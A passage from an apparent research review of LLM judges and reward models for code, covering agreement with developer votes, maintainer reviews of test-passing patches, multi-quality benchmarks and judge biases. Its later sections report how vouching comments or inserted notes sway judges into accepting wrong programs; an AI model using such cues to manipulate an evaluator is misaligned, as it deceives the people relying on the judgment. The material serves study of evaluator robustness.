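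Gemini 3 Flash matched the user's choice on 65.6% of pairs from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the agent's record as well. Chance accuracy is 50% on these pairs, so the figures aren't comparable with those from BigCodeReward. Chi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 earlier votes, and adding the agent's record raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%. A third judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, showed no clear gain from screenshots or interaction. Chi and colleagues suspect that it uses visual information poorly.

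Even an agent that chose actions at random gave some of the benefit, which suggests that getting past the first screen matters. But the gains are small, and the best judge still disagrees with the user on three pairs in ten after an agent has used both websites.

The same study includes a more objective task, in which judges decide whether a game meets a stated requirement, such as the player being able to stand on a platform. Using the game raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%. However, 323 of the 412 requirements were not met, so a judge that always answered "not met" would be right 78% of the time.

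### Completions, edits and chat

In March 2026, Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges on 500 pairs from each of their three settings: code completion, code editing and chat. The judges included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, several models trained to judge, and two small reward models.

The completion data includes only cases where the programmer accepted the second suggestion, since people may take the first without looking at the second. A panel of people also tried to predict the original choice on 30 examples from each setting.

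| Setting | Best overall accuracy | Best consistent accuracy | Panel | 95% range for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 60.8% | 68.1% | 83.3% | 66% to 93% |
| Editing | 47.0% | 56.1% | 66.7% | 49% to 81% |
| Chat | 57.6% | 67.4% | 70.0% | 52% to 83% |

Consistent accuracy excludes pairs where the judge changes its choice when the answers are swapped, while overall accuracy seems to count them as wrong. GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy on chat is 32.4%. If those pairs earned half credit, a score that low would mean the model picked the answer people rejected more often than the one they preferred, which is hard to believe.

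Counting flips as wrong disadvantages LLM judges relative to people, who made each prediction only once, and reward models, whose verdicts can't flip. This probably explains why GRM-Gemma-2B, a reward model with only 2 billion parameters, has the best overall score on completions. Consistent accuracy instead favors LLM judges, because it drops the pairs on which the judge was least sure. Averaging accuracy over the two orders would be fairer. The chat judge with 63.8% consistent and 19.0% overall accuracy would average about 54% if all the remaining pairs were flips.

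Mittal and colleagues report that the best judges are 12 to 23 points less accurate than people. Both ends of that range come from overall accuracy, where the gap is 12.4 points for chat (70.0 − 57.6) and 22.5 for completions (83.3 − 60.8). They report a gap of 15.9 points for edits, but the same subtraction gives 19.7 (66.7 − 47.0). The gaps in consistent accuracy are smaller, at 15.2 points for completions, 10.6 for edits and 2.6 for chat.

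The panel's scores are also uncertain. On edits, it was right on 20 of 30 examples, which guessing could also produce. On completions, where the panel did best, the lower end of its range is above the best judge's overall accuracy but slightly below the best consistent accuracy.

Some judges also received incomplete prompts. The Skywork critic matched 49% of programmers' choices when the whole completion prompt fit in its context window (the amount of text it can read at once) and 32% when the prompt had to be cut. Programmers choose completions that suit the surrounding file, so cutting the file removes information that helps predict their choices.

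### What people and judges weigh differently

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a judge disagrees with developers. TRACE, the method in Mittal and colleagues' paper, looks for the reasons in four steps:

1. **Propose criteria.** GPT-4o reads pairs of responses and lists ways in which they differ, such as "explicitness and clarity" or "conciseness". Three engineers also explain their own preferences on 30 pairs from each setting. A language model merges the suggestions into ten criteria per setting.
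2. **Score each pair.** GPT-5.1 decides which response is stronger on each criterion. It sees the pair in both orders, and if its answer changes, the pair gets a neutral score on that criterion.
3. **Fit the choices.** A logistic regression finds the weights on the ten criteria that best predict which response people chose. A separate regression for each judge does the same for that judge's choices.
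4. **Compare the weights.** If a judge's weight on a criterion is higher than the human weight, the judge cares about it more than people do.

The regression uses the same sigmoid function as a reward model:

P(first response chosen) = sigmoid(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀)

Each x is the pair's score on one criterion, and each β is the weight on that criterion. Suppose x is +1 if the first response is stronger, −1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is. In the k-th largest example, the pair might score +1 on explicitness because response A has comments and descriptive names. It would score −1 on functional alignment because A mishandles duplicates. If the pair scores 0 on the other criteria, and people's weights are 0.9 for explicitness and 0.3 for functional alignment, a person picks A with probability sigmoid(0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.65.

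On completions, GPT-5's weight was 0.50 lower than people's for explicitness and 0.57 higher for functional alignment. Applying those gaps to the invented human weights gives sigmoid(0.40 − 0.87) = 0.38, so GPT-5 would usually pick B, judging the bug correctly but mispredicting which code the developer prefers.

On completions, GPT-5 mini, the Skywork critic and two smaller models also gave explicitness too little weight, which fits the stock-price case. In chat, by contrast, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and the Skywork critic favoured longer explanations of the code more than users did, and users tended to prefer shorter ones. Three judges also gave too little weight to whether an answer used details specific to the user's problem. For edits, DeepSeek-R1 undervalued explicit code, while the Skywork critic overvalued it.

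Mittal and colleagues count 35 statistically significant gaps. But 13 judges and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons, and with 95% intervals about 20 would look significant by chance even if no judge differed from people. The test also treats the human weights as exact, although they are estimated from the same 500 pairs. If the estimate of one human weight is too high, every judge will seem to undervalue that criterion, so finding the same gap in several judges isn't independent confirmation.

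The scores also depend on how GPT-5.1 interprets the criteria. When the team repeated the scoring, the results were very similar (a correlation of 0.91). This suggests that the model applies criteria such as "clarity" consistently, but a programmer may mean something else by the word. The findings are best treated as hypotheses to test directly, for example by shortening the explanations in a set of chat answers and checking whether the judges' accuracy changes.

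### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

Maintainers of open-source projects have more at stake than people who vote on a website, because they have to maintain any code that gets merged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches as they would in real life. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

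The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, adjusted for inconsistency in their own decisions. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A preference dataset that marks a patch as "chosen" because it passed the tests would contain many patches that a maintainer would reject.

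To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know where each patch came from, accepted only 68% of them. METR divided all acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts from 35 points to 24.

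With only 47 patches, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers' answers to a different question are firmer evidence that noise isn't the main cause. They estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or higher. When METR counted patches rated at least 80% as successes, the models' scores were still only about half of their scores on the tests.

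The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, the difference could be due to the project or the reviewer. The models had a single attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. METR didn't test whether an LLM judge could predict the maintainers' verdicts.

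### Google's rubric-based patch judge

Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) tested an LLM judge on a similar task in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They used 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's own code. Automated tools called sanitizers had found the bugs, which include memory errors and threads that interfere with each other. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the judge had to decide whether it was also a valid fix.

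The team first measured how well people agree. Three engineers each wrote a rubric, a list of what a valid fix must do, for each of five bugs, and used their own rubrics to judge 52 patches. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31. When an engineer judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49. Pairs of engineers who used the same rubric had kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from different ideas of what a valid fix was.

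Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from each bug report and its known correct fix, and two people reviewed it. Gemini then used the rubric to judge each patch valid or invalid. Three engineers labeled all 115 patches using the same rubrics and discussed disagreements until they agreed on one label.

The judge's kappa with those labels was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the engineers had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all 115. The second figure is easy to mistake for a score on the disputed patches. The published rates are enough to work out what happened on those:

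| Consensus label and judge's verdict | 81 undisputed patches | 34 disputed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, accepted | 33 | 8 |
| Valid, rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Invalid, accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Invalid, rejected | 38 | 11 |
| Judge right | 88% | 56% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The judge was right on 19 of the 34 disputed patches, whereas rejecting all 34 would have been right on 25. Its main fault is that it accepts too many invalid patches. Its rejections are nearly always correct, as the engineers' consensus was that 49 of the 52 patches it rejected were invalid. This makes it more useful for filtering out bad patches than for confirming good ones.

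The engineers disagreed about whether the code worked in only two of the 34 disputed patches. In 15, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. In nine, they differed over whether to accept unnecessary changes, and in eight the rubric was unclear. The judge's 25 mistakes fall into the same categories, except that none concerned whether the code worked.

Separating the patches by whether people agreed also changes how reliable the human comparison is, a problem He and colleagues found with disputed items. The scores on all 115 patches avoid this problem. The average engineer's initial verdicts agreed with the final consensus at 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the judge. The engineers had some advantage because each helped form the consensus.

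The judge's performance also depended on people editing the rubrics. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a valid fix didn't need to meet. With the unedited drafts, kappa on all the patches fell from 0.57 to 0.38, about the same as when the judge compared each patch with the known fix (0.39). The unedited rubrics often required a fix like the original, so the judge rejected a third of the valid patches. Shi and colleagues tested only sanitizer bugs, one system for writing patches and one judge model, so these figures may not apply to ordinary feature work.

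### Poor judges or noisy votes?

Judges that match 60% to 70% of developers' choices may not capture what developers want, but single votes may also be too erratic for anyone to predict. A better judge would help only with the first problem, because the second requires better votes.

The experiments with program output show that noise in the users' votes can't explain all of a judge's errors. The votes, and the noise in them, are the same whether or not the judge is given the output. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gains 7.5 points when it is given the output, so it must have been losing those points because it lacked information the users had.

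Judges can also be compared with people who predict the same votes. Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers relabel 470 of the study's sessions, running all the code without knowing how the user had voted. One matched the user on 80.4% of votes and the other on 86.0%, and they agreed with each other on 83.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best judge, matched 66.2% of all the votes. That is 34 points short of perfect agreement, but the experts also fell short, by about half as much. A perfect judge might match more votes than either expert, because the highest achievable accuracy is above the rate at which two people agree.

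Votes from WebDev Arena, where users also vote between two models' web pages, look noisier. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts relabeled 100 pairs of these pages. They matched the original votes only 53.0% of the time and agreed with each other 65.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about ties. When nobody called a tie, the experts matched the votes 77.4% of the time and each other 91.3% of the time.

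The experts agreed with each other on 91.3% of pairs, so by the formula for the human ceiling, each matched a shared expert view about 95% of the time. They matched only 77.4% of votes, which implies that the voters followed that view about 80% of the time. A judge that always gave the expert answer would therefore score about 80% on these votes. Chi and colleagues' best judge scored 70% on votes from a similar site, so it may be only about 10 points below what is possible. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two websites and relies on a sample of 100 pairs.

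Li and colleagues then reduced the noise and tested the judges again. For each request, they made a tree of yes-or-no checks covering what the user wanted, how the page looks and how it behaves. Two annotators using these checks agreed on 92.0% of pairs, ties included. The team relabelled 654 pairs this way and tested 17 models on them. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 70.3%, while people scored 84.6%. Noisy votes can't be the whole problem, because a 14-point gap remained with clean labels.

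The remaining errors are mostly failures to work out what a page does. Judges treated two pages as different when the pages met the same requirement in different words, and models that read only the code gave credit for features that didn't work. An agent that clicked through each page missed working features because it couldn't operate them. The agent rated each page alone and scored 60.6%, close to the 60.9% GPT-4.1 scored when it also rated pages alone. GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% when it saw both pages together.

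The new labels, however, record which page better meets a list of checks, which is closer to correctness than to the taste that votes also reflect. Li and colleagues therefore show that judges misread web pages, but their results don't establish that judges also misread what users prefer. In the Google study, an explicit and carefully edited statement of what counted as a good fix brought both people and the judge closer to agreement. This hints that a good part of what looks like taste may be requirements that nobody wrote down.

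The balance between the two explanations differs by task. For programs that people can run and look at, experts predict votes much better than judges do, so better judges are possible. For small edits to existing code, there is too little evidence to tell whether better judges are possible. The best of them did little better than chance, but the panel's 20 correct predictions out of 30 could also be luck. If the panel's true accuracy is near 67%, it would take about 90 examples to show reliably that people can predict these choices.

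## Judging efficiency, security and readability

Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is far slower, uses far more memory, lets an attacker run commands on the machine, or is too tangled for another programmer to change safely. Models that write correct code don't reliably avoid these problems. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of their code, cites an earlier benchmark, NoFunEval, on which models that scored well on functional correctness generally struggled with efficiency, security and maintainability.

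### How each quality gets a label

Running time is the easiest of these qualities to label. Researchers run both programs on the same demanding input and mark the faster one as better. Because clock times are noisy, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) counts the processor instructions each program executes. This count varies less than clock time, though some instructions take much longer than others.

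For security, Liu and colleagues started from 351 Python vulnerabilities found by static analysers, which scan source code for dangerous patterns. GPT-4o repaired the code, and the team ran the analysers again to confirm each fix. The resulting labels are only as reliable as the analysers, which Paul and colleagues point out look for predefined surface patterns and miss vulnerabilities that depend on other code or on run-time behaviour. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists several benchmarks that run security tests on the program instead. It also lists one that combines static analysis with an LLM judge, so its labels are a poor check on other LLM judges.

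Researchers have no such tool for measuring readability, so they often use a codebase's history. They treat the version after a commit, or saved change, as better because someone made the effort to replace the old one.

### Is the later version better?

Many commits have nothing to do with quality and need to be filtered out. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to judge whether each of 22,469 Python commits clearly improved the code, and kept 92%. One rejected commit let a program start even when an optional package was missing. The model labeled the change minor, though it prevents a crash.

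Paul and colleagues filter more strictly. They keep single-file changes that were merged through a pull request and never reverted, and they use only openly licensed GitHub projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten issues. Small classifiers pick out commits that seem to concern one of the five qualities. Several language models then rate each change on that quality from 1 to 5 and remove changes with mixed or unclear purposes. Another model then writes a task description that either version of the code could satisfy.

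A merge shows that the maintainers accepted a change as a whole. The new version may still be worse in some respects. Suppose response B from the k-th largest example sits in a program that asks about the same long list thousands of times, and a developer commits this replacement:

```python
_seen = {}

def kth_largest(v, k):
    key = tuple(v)
    if key not in _seen:
        _seen[key] = sorted(set(v), reverse=True)
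    s = _seen[key]
    return s[k-1] if k <= len(s) else None
```

Repeated calls no longer sort the list, so the program runs faster. But `_seen` keeps a copy of every list it has received, so memory use keeps growing, and the function is harder to follow. "Later is better" is right for running time, wrong for memory and doubtful for readability. Paul and colleagues' filter could easily let this commit through, because the developer had one clear purpose. Their scale reserves the top two ratings for changes that introduce no new issues, but that would rule out a high rating here only if the rating models detected the growing dictionary and classified it as an issue.

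A pair of programs labelled by speed is good training data if the label specifies running time. In Paul and colleagues' training set, about 65% of examples name exactly one quality, 20% list all the qualities and 15% name none. In the last two groups, the label would mark the faster program as better without limiting that judgment to running time.

### What developers could judge in 2024

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, CodePrefBench, was an early attempt to test judges on several qualities at once. Of its 1,364 pairs, 145 are labelled with developers' own preferences and the rest using tests, instruction counts or static analysers. Eighteen developers also judged these pairs, three to a pair, and the majority decided. Ties earned half a point, but readers can use the published scores and tie ranges to work out how often the developers were right when they did choose.

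| Quality | Pairs | Developers' score | Ties | Right when they chose | Llama-3.1-405B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The developers called 153 of the 207 security pairs ties, chose correctly on 47 and wrongly on seven. Their score looks little better than guessing mainly because they saw no difference in most pairs. In one of the wrong cases, all three developers preferred code that used Python's `os.popen` to code that used `subprocess.run`. `os.popen` passes its text to a shell, so an attacker who controls part of that text can run commands.

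The models' near-perfect security scores are less impressive than they look. In the examples Liu and colleagues give, the two programs differ in one well-known function or algorithm, such as SHA-1 against the safer SHA-256. A model that has memorised a list of risky functions will do well on such pairs, and so will the kind of tool that labelled them, a static analyser. Judging efficiency depends more on things the code doesn't show. For example, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred a hand-written counting loop to Python's built-in `count`, which is faster because it runs optimised C code.

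Three developers judged each pair, taking 7.8 minutes each on average, or 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10 per pair using California's minimum wage, so hiring programmers at market wages would cost more. At that rate, judging the 350,000 pairs that Paul and colleagues later collected would have cost over $2 million and taken about 136,000 hours. Most of the security judgments would have been ties.

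### Themis-CodeRewardBench

In May 2026, Paul and colleagues published a much larger benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, with 8,866 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Some pairs come from existing datasets, including contest solutions paired with faster versions the same person wrote later, and the security pairs from CodePrefBench. The rest come from commits that passed the filter described above.

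| Quality | Pairs | Mined commits among them |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 825 |
| Running time | 1,309 | 238 |
| Memory use | 289 | 252 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 |
| Security | 991 | 769 |

The team tested about 50 reward models. These are seven of them, including the largest and smallest of the team's own Themis-RM models:

| Reward model | All pairs | Correctness | Running time | Memory | Readability | Security |
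|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 78.4% | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 62.9% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.5% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 45.4% | 56.8% | 41.8% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 30.2% |
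| LMUnit-72B | 27.9% | 39.1% | 20.2% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 14.5% |

The older models are much less accurate on other qualities than on correctness. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores 88.8% on correctness but 61.3% on running time. AceCodeRM-32B drops from 73.7% on correctness to 40.5% on memory, where it failed to prefer the version that used less memory in 172 of 289 pairs. The "all pairs" column hides much of this drop because 54% of the pairs test correctness. If each quality counted equally, Nemotron's average would fall to 71.1% and AceCodeRM's to 53.6%, while Themis-RM-32B's would stay above 91%.

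Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for qualities other than correctness. That description fits AceCodeRM but seems too harsh for Athene-RM-70B, which scores at least 75% on memory, readability and security. The comparison also disadvantages the older models, because most weren't built to follow a stated criterion. A model that scores overall quality might reasonably score B higher than the faster version above, which would count as a mistake on a running-time pair.

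### Training Themis-RM

The Themis-RM models are Qwen3 language models trained further in two rounds. The first round uses about 110,000 pairs, mostly on general helpfulness and relevance. The second uses the 350,000 code pairs, which include 126,586 commits as well as contest solutions, synthetic security fixes and working programs into which a model inserted bugs. In the efficiency pairs from two of the sources, the chosen program is at least five times as efficient as the rejected one.

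Both rounds use the Bradley–Terry loss with two extra terms:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ ln p(chosen) + μ (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here p(chosen) is the probability that the model, acting as an ordinary language model, would generate the chosen response. Raising it helps the reward model retain what it had already learned about code. The last term penalises pairs of scores that don't sum to zero, to keep both scores from drifting upwards together. The weight μ is small because larger values made the model worse, especially at ranking long lists of answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping both extra terms lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%, and skipping the first round as well lowered it to 85.1%.

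The variety of the pairs mattered more. An 8B model trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on running time. The older reward models showed a similar pattern, which suggests that they judge speed poorly because of what they were trained on. Training on one quality alone didn't make a model better at judging that quality either. The readability-only model scored 71.1% on readability, while the model trained on everything scored 86.1%, though it also had far more data.

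Naming the quality in the prompt helped less than one might expect:

| 8B model | All pairs | Running time | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the one relevant quality | 89.8% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| Same model, prompt lists every quality | 88.2% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Trained and tested without criteria | 87.9% | 80.8% | 82.1% |

The gain is about two points overall and four on readability. It may be small because the filter removed commits with mixed purposes, so a model can often infer which quality matters from the typical features of the two versions. The gain would probably be larger on pairs like the one with `_seen`, where the right answer depends on the question. A test could ask about the same pair twice, once for speed and once for memory, with opposite gold labels.

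Liu and colleagues saw a bigger effect when they removed the criterion from the prompts of two of their own models. Average accuracy fell by 5 points for one and 10 for the other, mostly in security and efficiency. But those models had always received a criterion in training, so the unfamiliar prompt may explain part of the loss.

### How far the 91.8% carries over

Themis-RM's training commits date from before March 2019, while the benchmark's date from June 2019 onwards and come from different repositories, so memorised code can't explain much of the score. But the same filter selected both sets, so the benchmark tests Themis-RM on new code chosen using the same idea of improvement. These mined commits make up 39% of the benchmark. Another 37% comes from three existing datasets whose training portions the team also used.

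That leaves 599 pairs that compare qualities other than correctness and have no such link to the training data. According to the published scores for each dataset, Themis-RM-32B gets 84% of these right and Athene-RM-70B gets 72%. On the other 3,489 pairs, they get 90% and 74%. Themis-RM therefore keeps most of its lead on the pairs without the link, at about 12 percentage points compared with 16 on the rest.

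Readability is the exception. Themis-RM-32B scores 90.2% on mined commits but 59.4% on 128 maintainability fixes from NoFunEval that a static analyser had verified. That is no better than an older 72-billion-parameter model and below a 1.8-billion-parameter one, which scores 67.2%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so chance could explain the ranking of these models but not the 31-point drop. Themis-RM seems to have learned the kind of tidying that its filter selects, which may not be what a particular team means by maintainable code.

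### Scores far below 50%

LMUnit-72B gets only 6.9% of pairs right on memory, where random guessing would get about half. Both LMUnit-72B and R3-Qwen3-14B write their scores as text, and Paul and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the coarseness of such scores, which can leave similar programs tied.

The paper doesn't state how it counts ties, but the scores leave little doubt that it counts them as errors. LMUnit scores 6.9% on memory use. If ties earned half a point, it would have to prefer the worse version in at least 86% of the pairs, which would mean it could reliably tell the versions apart but chose the wrong one. LMUnit much more likely gave most pairs equal scores. Its results on running time fit this explanation, since it scores 66.0% on pairs of separately written solutions and 3.8% on commits, where the two versions are usually much more alike.

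How a benchmark counts ties can greatly change a judge's score. In CodePrefBench, where ties earned half a point, the small model Gemma-2-9B scored 52.7% on security by calling about 95% of the pairs ties. If ties had counted as errors, it would have scored about 5%.

If ties get half credit, a model that judges a share c of pairs correctly can score at most (1 + c) / 2, which it reaches when every other pair is a tie. For R3-Qwen3-14B, that limit is 78% on correctness and 66% on memory. The Themis-RM model of the same size scores 93% and 94%, so it ranks higher with or without half credit. The order is less certain against weaker reward models. R3's 31.8% on memory is below AceCodeRM's 40.5%, but R3 could well score higher with half credit.

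### Why thinking models can win one contest and lose the other

Paul and colleagues conclude that scalar reward models, which output a number directly, are better suited to scoring single responses than models that reason in text. In Jiang and colleagues' pairwise tests, thinking models performed far better than the others. These results are compatible because a pairwise judge doesn't have to turn its reasoning into a number. When a model rates each version separately on a coarse scale, a small difference is lost, but a scalar model can record it with scores such as 1.31 and 1.27.

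The format can matter a lot on CodePrefBench's security pairs. Llama-3-8B scored 90.3% when Liu and colleagues showed it both programs and named security as the criterion. R3-Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, scored 25.4% on 173 of those pairs when it rated each program alone. Half credit for ties would have raised its score to at most 63%. Training also matters. Themis-RM-32B also rates programs alone but scores 96.0% on the same 173 pairs, while Nemotron, a scalar model without Themis's training, scores 60.1%.

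## Verdicts that change when the code does not

### Instability, bias and error

An unstable judge gives different verdicts on exactly the same input. Language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones, so their reasoning can differ from run to run. A biased judge's verdicts shift in one direction because of something irrelevant to the question, such as variable names when the question is whether a program works. A judge that is neither unstable nor biased can still be wrong, because it misreads the code or the task and would do so every time.

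In the k-th largest example, only response B is correct. Suppose four judges compare it with response A ten times with A's comments and ten times without them.

| Judge | Picks B, with A's comments | Picks B, without A's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unstable | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Biased towards comments | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Overlooks duplicates | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

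The judge that overlooks duplicates is wrong every time, but comments don't affect its verdicts and two of its runs always agree. Two runs of the sound judge also always agree, while two runs of the biased judge would agree 82% of the time and two runs of the unstable judge 50%. Agreement between runs measures only stability, so it can't replace a gold label.

### Small changes to the program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how judges react to changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 beginner contest problems and removed the comments. Six judges marked each program, on its own, as correct or incorrect, then marked it again after one of six changes. Four changes added comments that presented the author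 as an expert, presented the author as a novice, vouched for the code, or misdescribed the task. The other two replaced the variable names with random letters or added a function that the program never calls.

These are the results for two of the judges on Python:

| Judge and version of the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 84.7% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
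| GPT-4o, comment vouching for the code | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged | 49.0% | 16.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comment vouching for the code | 83.3% | 41.9% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comments misdescribing the task | 24.5% | 7.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random variable names | 50.0% | 18.1% | 66.0% |

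The comments mostly changed how readily the judges accepted a program. GPT-4o's overall accuracy barely changed, because its gains on one group of programs, correct or incorrect, offset most of its losses on the other. Llama became more accurate when the code had a favourable comment, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment made it more likely to accept them. A benchmark that treated every program alike and reported only overall accuracy could miss a bias of this size.

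A comment vouching for a program does more harm when only one of the two programs has it. GPT-4o normally accepts correct Python programs 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If only the wrong program had the comment, the gap would shrink to 36 points.

Comments that misdescribed the task changed accuracy on correct or incorrect programs by an average of 15.3 points across judges and programming languages. Comments from a supposed novice changed it by 5.6 points, and random variable names by 4.3. A single unused function had a smaller effect with no clear direction. The average change varied little by language, from 7.4 points for C++ to 8.0 for Python.

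Larger models were not better overall at resisting misleading comments. Comments that misdescribed the task moved GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 16.1, and they moved the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 19.1 points and the 8-billion one by 11.7. Perhaps larger models take more notice of comments because they understand them better. Comments that vouched for the code moved the larger Llama slightly less than the smaller one, by 24.7 points compared with 28.7.

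Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. This halved the average change on incorrect Python programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but reduced it only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. It helped a good deal when the task was misdescribed, but very little when comments vouched for the code. It also lowered accuracy on the unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

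Judges can also change their verdicts when code is rewritten but still does the same thing. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, started with 332 functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both correctly approved, then made small edits such as replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. GPT-4 rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. They report no second verdict on the unchanged functions, so some of these reversals may have happened without the edits, particularly as the test included only functions that GPT-4 had approved the first time.

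### When a comment is evidence

A comment that misdescribes the task doesn't affect what a program returns, but in everyday code it is a weak sign that the author solved a different problem. A judge that can't follow the code therefore has some reason to give the comment weight, while one that can should base its verdict on what the code does.

A useful distinction is whether a reader can check the comment against the program. In the k-th largest example, a comment explaining that the list keeps its duplicates would lead a judge directly to A's bug. A's actual docstring describes the result as the k-th largest distinct value, which is what the author intended but not what the code does. A judge that checks this claim against the code can find the bug, but one that accepts it as a description of the code is likely to miss it. A remark about the author's experience gives the judge nothing to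 check.

Stripping every comment removes the useful ones too, and it lowered the judges' accuracy by about a point in Jiang and colleagues' tests. It also makes no sense when the judge is assessing readability, which depends partly on comments and names. The programmers in Mittal and colleagues' completion data gave more weight to explicit, clear code than most judges did. A preference for well-commented code is therefore a bias if the gold label comes from tests, but may make a judge more accurate if the label comes from developers.

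### Notes about the answers

Zhao and colleagues kept the code the same and changed the prompt around it. They tested twelve cues on CodeJudgeBench's three tasks: the order of the answers, and eleven short notes that contrasted the answers on traits such as source, popularity, tone or length, each meant to favour the first answer. They ran the two Qwen judges once with the correct answer first and once with it second, so each note favoured the correct answer in the first run and the wrong answer in the second.

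These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation, with the last two columns worked out from the published accuracies:

| Subject of the note | Accuracy, right program first | Accuracy, right program second | Average | First program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58% |
| Tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 92% |
| Revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 85% |
| Expert guidance | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% | 77% |
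| The judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 54.9% | 59% |
| Length | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 29% |

With the note about tone, this judge's accuracy is very high in one column and very low in the next. Its average stays near 50% in every row, so it could hardly tell the programs apart and the notes determined its verdicts. The note about length made it less likely to choose the answer the note was meant to favour. Qwen3-4B had some ability to judge these pairs, and the notes changed its accuracy less. The note about tone raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 76.4% when the right program came first and lowered it from 75.4% to 66.9% when it came second.

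Zhao and colleagues tested a third judge, a GPT model whose version they don't give, only on pairs with the correct answer first. Its accuracy on test generation fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note credited the correct answer to a well-known model. Because the note favored the correct answer, following it can't explain the drop. Either the note made the judge less likely to choose the answer it credited, or it interfered with the judge's reasoning, and these explanations can't be separated without results for the other order. The same note raised accuracy on code repair from 82.9% to 86.3%. In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues attribute the 62.5% figure to a different note, about formatting and trivia, but their detailed results list 61.0% for that note.

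They also ran each judge twice on identical prompts:

| Judge, no note | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

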